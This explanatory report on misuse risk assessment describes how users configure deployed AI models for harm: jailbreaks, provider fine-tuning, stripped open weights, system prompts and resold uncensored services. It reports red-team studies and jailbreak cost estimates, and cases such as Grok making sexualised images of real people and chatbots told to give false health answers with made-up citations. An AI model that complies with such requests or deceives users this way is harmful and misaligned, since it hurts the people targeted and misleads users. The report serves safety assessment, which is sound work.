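# How easily users can configure deployed AI models for harm, and how to count this in misuse risk assessment

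## What it means to configure a deployed AI model for harm

A deployed AI model is a trained system that people outside the company that built it can use. The best known are large language models, which answer questions, write computer code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks over many steps. Configuring a model means changing how it behaves by giving it instructions, connecting it to tools, training it further or altering its trained parameters, known as weights. Nearly all configuring is harmless. For example, a law firm might set up a model to draft contracts in its house style. But users can also configure a model in the same ways to help with fraud, computer break-ins or weapons. Misuse risk assessment means estimating how likely and how serious that harm is. Assessors start from a model that is already deployed and ask who could configure it for harm, what resources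 they would need, and how much that would matter.

A case from 2026 shows why the last part of the question needs separate work. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded models of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai that published the work. The researchers judged that the release significantly increased what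 malicious actors could do but also helped defenders.

A week later, Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The two findings are compatible because a bypass rate measures how easily someone can configure the model, not who would do so or what they would gain over the tools they already had. The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence, since the developer gets no log when someone runs a downloaded model.

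### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it broad abilities but no built-in tendency to decline anything. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a second stage in which developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. They also have people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. After this, the model will usually decline a request for, say, bomb-making instructions. But the report also points out that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Most ways of misusing a model depend on that fact, because the model still has the knowledge and the user only has to get it out.

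Because trained refusal is leaky, developers put more layers around it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out what a hypothetical developer might use:

- A filter reads each request and blocks harmful ones, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Both log what they catch.
- Users who keep making suspicious requests get a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Human reviewers report the worst cases to the authorities.
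- Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to come back under another name.
- The developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), and retrains the model and its filters against new ones every 24 hours.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the engineering term "defence-in-depth" for this kind of layering. No single layer has to be very good. Together, the layers make attempts less worthwhile, since a user who fails may lose their account as well as a few minutes spent typing, and a method that succeeds may stop working the next day.

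Nearly all of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, which removes most of the layers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that users can trivially disable any filter that comes with such a model, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally. The developer also cannot take the model back. The paper compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside evaluators found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

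Websites that distribute open-weight models can still take copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. The only protections inside a downloaded model are its refusal training, which the new owner can undo, and any filtering the developer did to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

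### Six routes to a harmful configuration

The table orders the routes roughly by how much work they require from the user, except for the last, which lets the user skip that work.

| Route | What the user does | What the user must have | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks for the harmful help directly | An account | Every layer |
| Standing instructions or added tools | Writes instructions that apply to every conversation, or connects the model to other software | An account, often a paid one for developers; some programming for tools | Every layer |
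| Jailbreak | Finds a form of prompt that the safeguards fail to stop | An account, probably several; patience; skill at handling models | Monitoring, bans and patches |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Uploads a small set of examples, on which the provider trains a private copy | A paid account, the examples, basic technical skill | Screening of users and examples; monitoring and bans |
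| Altering downloaded weights | Retrains or edits a copy of the model | Suitable hardware, owned or rented; moderate technical skill | Trained refusal, until the user removes it; gaps in what the model learned |
| Obtaining someone else's configuration | Copies a jailbreak, downloads an altered model or pays for a service | A link or a modest sum; hardware, if the user runs the model | Patches and bans if the model is hosted; otherwise only takedowns |

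Sometimes the first route is enough. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers two years of the institute's testing, records malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak, because safeguards covered a category of misuse unevenly.

Standing instructions (a "system prompt") and tools affect what a model can do as well as which requests it refuses. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks refining one leading model's instructions, tools and surrounding software, the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An assessor who tests a model only without added instructions or tools may therefore underestimate what a user could get it to do.

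The institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it has tested. This took its experts anywhere from minutes to many hours, depending on the system. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Fine-tuning through a provider's service falls between using a hosted model and using an open-weight one. The user changes the model's behaviour without holding the weights, and the provider can inspect the training examples first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening customers, rejecting suspicious sets of examples and comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. These checks are reasonable because a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training.

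Altering downloaded weights takes more technical knowledge than typing a prompt, but it isn't always harder. In the institute's tests, experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, and about as fast as poorly defended hosted ones. A user with the right hardware may find the fifth route easier than the third.

### Uplift, baseline and two kinds of skill

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available (the baseline), so getting an answer from the model is not in itself uplift.

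A model's measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, as a harmless example shows. Suppose 100 people who have never done any plumbing try to fix a dripping tap using web searches and videos, and 60 succeed. Another 100 beginners also have an AI model, and 75 succeed, so the model's uplift is 15 people in 100. If the first group had worked with no help at all and only 20 had succeeded, the uplift would seem to be 55. If the first group had also used a different free model and 74 had succeeded, the uplift would be 1.

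Comparisons can include more than success rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from the company's own platform, treats uplift as how much more harm is done with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This approach suits cases where offenders could already do the task but now do it faster or to more victims.

The baseline also changes over time, because it includes other models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The release may still have made misuse easier, because those older models were hosted behind filters and bans, so they belonged to an offender's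 baseline only to the extent that the offender could get past the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that if assessors compare each release only with what is already out, every release can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

Uplift also depends on the person's skill at handling AI models (writing prompts, getting past safeguards, retraining) and their skill in the harmful field itself, such as chemistry or network security. Assessors need to consider the two separately. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, but don't specify the person's skill with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests include a level called "technical non-expert", with a data analyst as an example. Such a person might find it routine to retrain a model and still be unable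 to tell whether the attack code it writes would work. A professional chemist might be able to judge a model's chemistry advice but not know how to retrain the model or get past its safeguards.

Tests of safeguards mostly measure the first skill by counting how often a model complies. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

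### Finding cost and copying cost

People who can't work out a harmful configuration themselves can often reuse someone else's. The finding effort is what the first person puts into working out the configuration, and the copying effort is what each later person puts into reusing it. Suppose one expert works for 40 hours on a jailbreak and posts it, and 1,000 people then spend 10 minutes each locating and using it. The average effort is about 12 minutes per person. As more people copy the jailbreak, the average gets closer to the copying effort of 10 minutes.

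People who find jailbreaks don't necessarily intend harm. Clymer and colleagues expect that once a model is public, many people will look for ways around its safeguards, and some will share what they find with people who plan to cause harm. Their hypothetical developer therefore watches the black market and buys up jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the distribution site Hugging Face in July 2026 whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The count does not measure how capable the models are or what people do with them, and removing a model's refusals does not show that the person who did it intended a crime. But the security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between determined criminals removing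 safeguards themselves and anyone being able to download the result.

Others sell access. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an unrestricted AI service sold by subscription on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that another such service turned out to be reselling jailbroken access to a hosted model. That service appears in ordinary search results and has a public page with five price levels. Sellers like these need to find a working method only once, and all their customers can then use it.

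How long a copied harmful configuration keeps working depends on who runs the model. The provider of a hosted model can patch a jailbreak, and then somebody has to find a new one. An altered open-weight model works for as long as anyone keeps the file. So making a harmful configuration hard to find gives lasting protection only if the provider can also keep it hard to copy, which is very difficult with open weights.

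### Who might try

A threat actor is a type of person or group that might cause harm. Assessors describe threat actors by their skill, money, time and aim, and four types cover most of the range.

The curious user has a free evening, no budget and no real plan. They try a plain request or a jailbreak seen online, and matter mainly because they might find a new jailbreak and post it. The lone offender intends harm but knows little about the field. This person resembles the novice described by Clymer and colleagues, who count an attempt at large-scale harm only once the person has spent more than two weeks on it. A criminal group wants money, has some to invest, and can hire specialists or buy a ready-made configuration. It treats lost accounts as a business expense. A state team has experts, months or years to work, and its own hardware. Safeguards on any one model hinder it least, and because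 it already has expertise in the field, AI probably adds more to its speed and scale than to its abilities.

The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involve suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals, along with commercial spyware vendors, which fall somewhere between a criminal group and a state team. The company presents these as its most notable and novel cases, so they show that such actors exist but not how common each type is. It also believes the types are becoming more alike. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that, in the company's view, elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and lone individuals can now create threats that were out of reach a year earlier.

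However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Users who lack the skill can easily get a copy that someone else has already modified, but that doesn't give them a reason to misuse it. A risk estimate therefore also needs a rough estimate of how many people want to do harm.

The assessor first tests what the model will do on plain instructions, then measures the skill, time and money needed to get past a hosted model's safeguards and to retrain or alter a model. Next, the assessor measures what the configured model adds to a person's abilities (the uplift), compares this with what earlier technologies already allowed, and checks it against recorded misuse. The assessor then estimates the risk from effort and uplift together, rates the finding and decides what to do about it.

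## Testing what plain instructions are enough to do

The easiest way to misuse a model is to ask it for harmful help, or to write standing instructions, without trying to defeat any safeguard. An assessor should test this before anything harder, because anyone with an account can do it. If a model writes threatening messages on request, it matters little how long an expert would need to jailbreak it. A model that takes a long time to jailbreak may still answer some harmful requests directly, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

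### Where a plain request ends

The assessor needs to decide in advance what counts as a plain instruction. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards in every case, and that staff got past them with common bypass techniques. The test therefore measured jailbreaking, and provides little evidence of what the chatbots would have done for someone who gave up at the first refusal.

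A reasonable rule is to count a request as plain if the user words it naturally, even if they give a reason, try again or ask follow-up questions. Using a known technique for defeating refusals counts as a jailbreak. False reasons are a borderline case, but people make them up without any training, so a test that excludes them will underestimate what ordinary users can get.

The reason a user gives for a request can greatly affect whether a model complies. In summer 2026 the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its article on the results, *Guardrails Under Test*, describes nearly 2,500 graded responses to requests based on ways terrorists could misuse AI. Testers sent each request once, without follow-ups or jailbreaks. In some versions they stated a harmful aim, in others they gave no aim, and in still others they claimed to be researchers.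 When they changed only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests the models complied with rose from 17% to 42%.

The models refused outright in 57% of responses. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the opening lines would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

The article describes all its figures as lower bounds because a real user can ask again. That is fair, but the sample also included two models whose refusal training someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the overall figure includes them and every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 models refused about 61% of the time.

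Repeating each request is a simple way to make such a test more realistic. Suppose a model answers a particular harmful request one time in ten. A tester who asks once will probably record a refusal, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent. The assessor should also have people without special AI skills write the requests in their own words, cover several types of harm, and run every request through both the consumer app and the developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software.

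The same nonprofit followed with a larger test in October 2026, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is defensible for such a serious harm, but the failure rate shouldn't be read as the chance that a user gets help. A model that fully answers 1 in 200 mass-casualty requests on average would fail a test containing 200 of them about 63% of the time.

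### Turning a model into a disinformation chatbot

A user can use standing instructions to build a chatbot for other people. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would work for health disinformation. The researchers instructed five leading models through their developer interfaces to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI), Grok Beta (xAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) and Llama 3.2-90B Vision (Meta). The researchers then asked the resulting chatbots ten health questions, including whether sunscreen causes skin cancer.

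Four of the five chatbots gave disinformation every time and Claude did so 40% of the time, according to The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?*. Some answers cited studies that don't exist, such as one linking 5G phone masts to lower sperm concentration. Users can't see such instructions, as Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) points out, so someone asking about sunscreen would have no sign that anyone had told the model to lie.

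Configuring the models for harm took very little effort, since the same written instructions worked on four companies' models without retraining. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), one of the researchers says that the partial resistance of some models proves effective safeguards are technically achievable. Claude's greater resistance gives this some support, but its 40% failure rate would still be enough for anyone who wanted to run a disinformation site.

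The researchers mainly tested developer interfaces, but they also looked at the GPT Store, where OpenAI lets people share customised versions of ChatGPT. RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*, an article in a magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that publicly available chatbots there produced health disinformation 97% of the time. Anyone who finds one of these chatbots can get similar results with almost no effort.

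All five models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them. An assessor can reuse the study's design on a current model, but shouldn't reuse its percentages.

### Undressing people on request

At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X misused Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on a huge scale just by asking. They could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

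Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. They included the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and AI Forensics, a research group that published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
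| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing (including swimwear), or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

The shares differ partly because the counts use different definitions. The narrowest count implies about 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while CCDH's implies about 3 million of men, women and children. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

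OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. CCDH's definition doesn't support this, because it includes no test of consent and would count a picture that a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit. All three shares are based only on images that Grok produced, so they leave out requests it declined and aren't success rates. They measure the volume of misuse very well, but an assessor who wants to know how often such requests work has to send some and count the refusals.

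X first responded on 8 January by limiting image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered the reporters' questions.

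Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, but Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the US with limited government intervention.

Tools for making fake nude images already existed, but CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that Grok differed in being easy to use and part of a large social network. The numbers before and after 31 December are consistent with this, as output rose about fourteenfold within days. A new technique is unlikely to explain the rise, because users only had to reply to a post. An assessor running a plain-request test should therefore examine the product around the model as well as the model's answers.

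### Users who signal danger

Some requests are alarming only because of what the user has already said. A chatbot can safely give a map of a school to a new pupil's parents, but it shouldn't give one to somebody who has just been talking about school shootings. CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested how ten popular chatbots handled such requests in November and December 2025. The researchers set up accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios were based on real types of attack in the US and the EU, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's state of mind, such as racist remarks or slang from misogynist forums.

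On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

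Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The chatbots differed too much for chance to explain, so the test shows that some products responded much more to warning signs than others. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because some of the help, such as campus maps, is easy to find elsewhere. It would also have been useful to send the same questions from accounts that gave no sign of danger, to see whether the warning signs made each chatbot less likely to help. If a chatbot gave both sets of accounts the same answers, it was probably ignoring the signs.

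In a similar test in 2025, CCDH researchers had posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Its article, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, describes the same pattern as in the terrorism test. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI replied that it was still working on refining ChatGPT.

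### Why protection is uneven

In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. One likely reason is that journalists protecting sources need much of the same advice about avoiding detection as terrorists do, while few people have a good reason to ask how to build a bomb.

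The UK AI Security Institute says that categories of misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against without blocking useful requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of honest ones. If 80 out of 100 requests for a nerve agent recipe are malicious, the filter stops 72 of them and blocks one honest user. Suppose it also receives 10,000 requests for an email that looks as if it came from a bank, 100 of them from fraudsters and the rest from honest users such as bank staff and security trainers. It stops 90 fraudsters and blocks 495 honest users, many of whom will complain or go to a competitor.

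In practice the filter would do worse on the emails, because a fraudster's request and a trainer's request can be word for word the same and differ only in what the user intends to do with the answer. Harassment has the same problem, since a user might want an angry message for a novel or to send to a former partner. Whether a sexual image is harmful usually depends on consent, and a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit.

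Developers also invest less in these areas. The institute notes that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of misuse, and that a defence's strength depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Governments have similar priorities. Tech Against Terrorism says the security reviews Western governments want before release mainly target cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and treat terrorism as a secondary concern.

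Even new public measurements have this gap. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists child safety in the first version but leaves non-consensual sexual imagery for later. Starting where the right answer is clear is sensible, but a good score is therefore no evidence that a model resists the kind of misuse that spread across X eleven months earlier.

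Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since a successful biological attack could kill far more people than any single fraud. But fraud and harassment are much more common, and an assessor who tests only weapons requests will see only the area where the model refuses most reliably.

### Mistakes that distort the count

Test prompts are often unrealistic. Some in the October terrorism test opened by stating that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm, which few real offenders would write. Such prompts are useful as a minimum standard, because a model that answers them is failing even when the user declares harmful intent. A refusal is weak reassurance, though, because models in the earlier pilot complied much more often when the user claimed to be a researcher.

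Another mistake is to count every answer as a harmful one. One of the companies in the GAO test reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and said that its model had answered about a third harmlessly, refused a third, and redirected the user to something less harmful in a third. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh accepted that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but replied that his team had still got the information it was after. An assessor should report both how often the safeguards worked, as the company did, and whether a persistent user eventually succeeded, as Walsh did, and have an expert in the field judge whether each answer would really help. All four developers told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models,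 and said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail.

A test can just as easily reward a model for refusing too much. Artificial Analysis points out that if only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Its index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type and scores the answers to both. Scoring both matters most for fraud, harassment and images, where a developer could quickly raise its model's refusal rate by turning away many honest customers.

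Finally, testers sometimes use the developer interface and report the result as if it applied to the consumer product. An app usually adds the provider's standing instructions and may have extra filters, so the 100% rates in the health study don't show what the same companies' apps would have done. Testing only one version can also understate the risk. X's January restrictions applied only to Grok's account on the social network, while Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. A tester who checked only the account would have reported the problem as largely fixed.

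## Measuring the effort needed to get past a hosted model's safeguards

If a hosted model refuses plain requests, an assessor still needs to know how much work it takes to get past the refusals, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, sent harmful requests to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's own service. The model refused every request, but when the researchers tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the model's predecessor, it worked every time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) puts the effort at about 15 minutes.

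Testers measure this effort in hours, in dollars, or as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Yardstick | What testers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Working time until a skilled tester has a reliable jailbreak | How long anyone else would take |
| Dollars | What the provider charges for the attempts needed to find a jailbreak | Wages, and the cost of building the testing tools |
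| Chance per attempt | Share of attempts that get a harmful answer | What each attempt costs, and how many a user can make before a ban |

The same model's safeguards can look strong by one measure of effort and weak by another. A program that tries thousands of prompts overnight might cost $500 and need ten minutes of human attention, while an expert working by hand might need seven hours and spend less than a dollar. An assessor should therefore choose the measure that matches what the threat actor is short of. For example, a criminal group can easily find $500 but may have nobody who can write the program.

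### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the better safeguards increased the time needed to find a jailbreak without making it less effective.

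The factor of 40 comes from comparing two different kinds of work. On the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes are roughly the time needed to copy an existing method. On the second, the expert had to develop a new method, so the 7 hours are the time needed to find one. If someone published that method and the developer didn't patch it, the next person might need only minutes.

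A single timing also gives a very uncertain estimate of the average time needed. If finding a jailbreak is mostly luck, with the same chance of success in every hour of work, one success after 7 hours is compatible with a true average from about 2 hours to more than 270. An assessor can narrow this range by having several experts attack the same model separately, and should report all of their times, including those of experts who gave up.

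The institute found that the time varied with the provider, the type of harm and the type of access. Some recent models could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. On the same model, jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find than jailbreaks for biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. Access through a fine-tuning service, or through an interface that lacks some of the usual safeguards, can expose further weaknesses. The 7-hour figure therefore applies to one model, one type of harm and one type of access, and would be a poor guide to how long a fraudster needs.

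An assessor also can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public contest. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability statistically accounting for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who might communicate with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow.

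Effort measured in hours is easy to understand, but the figure means little unless the testers explain what they counted. A useful report includes the number of testers, their experience, whether they knew how the safeguards worked, and whether the provider could ban their accounts. It also defines success, because getting one answer once is much easier than building a method that works across a whole field.

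### FAR.AI's large-scale test

To measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, automated the search for jailbreaks. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. In July 2026 the researchers published the results of running all 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

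The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and half were plainly harmful. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least 4 went on to another 24 requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to the full 72. The researchers called a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

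They also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, to see whether repetition alone would work. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. The jailbreaks therefore explain nearly all of the difference between these results and the ones below.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
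|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biological over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biological over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The costs are for the random search. The expert's candidates did far better on the two weaker models. For Grok, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert's and random candidates tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains. A cheap random search may therefore be enough to show a developer where its safeguards are weak, even if it greatly underestimates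 how weak they are.

The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. The researchers used AI graders to decide which answers were harmful, and checked the graders against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to be measured at 75%. The misses are probably concentrated on certain requests, so the real effect should be smaller, but they still make jailbreaks harder to detect. They are unlikely to explain the zeros, since people who read 200 attempts on earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

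Newer versions were not always safer. With the expert's help, the researchers found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### How the cost formula works

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. The researchers divided what they spent on attempts against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok this implies total spending of about $3,700, and for Gemini about $5,000. These averages are a fair way to compare models, but an attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what somebody would spend to find just one. The formula multiplies four numbers:

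*expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor*

- The price per attempt is the provider's average charge for one request and its answer.
- The attempts per candidate depend on how the attacker tests. The researchers imagine someone who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than 4, and otherwise tests it on 103 in total. The average is therefore 8 plus 95 times the share of candidates that survive the first test.
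- The candidates per success are the number of candidates an attacker works through, on average, before one passes both tests. If 20 in every 1,000 would pass, the attacker needs to try about 50.
- The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates have no distinctive building blocks in common. It rises as they become variations on a single idea.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first test, one in fifty passes both, and the redundancy factor is 2. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, so the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50. An attacker who skipped the first test and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would spend $515. With the study's real data, skipping the first test raises the estimates for Grok from between $102 and $206 to between $719 and $954, depending on the domain, and raises the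 highest estimate for Gemini from $581 to about $6,200.

The sample size of 103 comes from a standard calculation. The researchers wanted a test that would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, and correctly accept one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. The smallest sample that meets both requirements is 103. Halving the gap between the two rates would roughly quadruple the sample, and the cost would rise almost in proportion.

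Requiring proof that a method works on three-quarters of a field suits a scientist better than an offender. An offender who wants answers to six particular questions can stop as soon as they have them, so the formula may overstate the effort they need.

The redundancy factor is also open to question. If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, someone drawing at random from those 1,000 will need about 50 draws whether the 20 are near-copies or completely different. Similarity matters more to an attacker with different building blocks, who may find nothing if all 20 depend on one trick they don't know. The redundancy factor is therefore a reasonable allowance for not knowing what the attacker has, but it doesn't describe the search the researchers ran.

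### Why the published prices differ

The simple average and the formula's estimate of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. In the appendix, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search found anything. The simple average counts every universal jailbreak in full, while the formula gives less weight to those that only just reach 75% and adjusts for near-copies. Many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks probably fall into one of these two groups.

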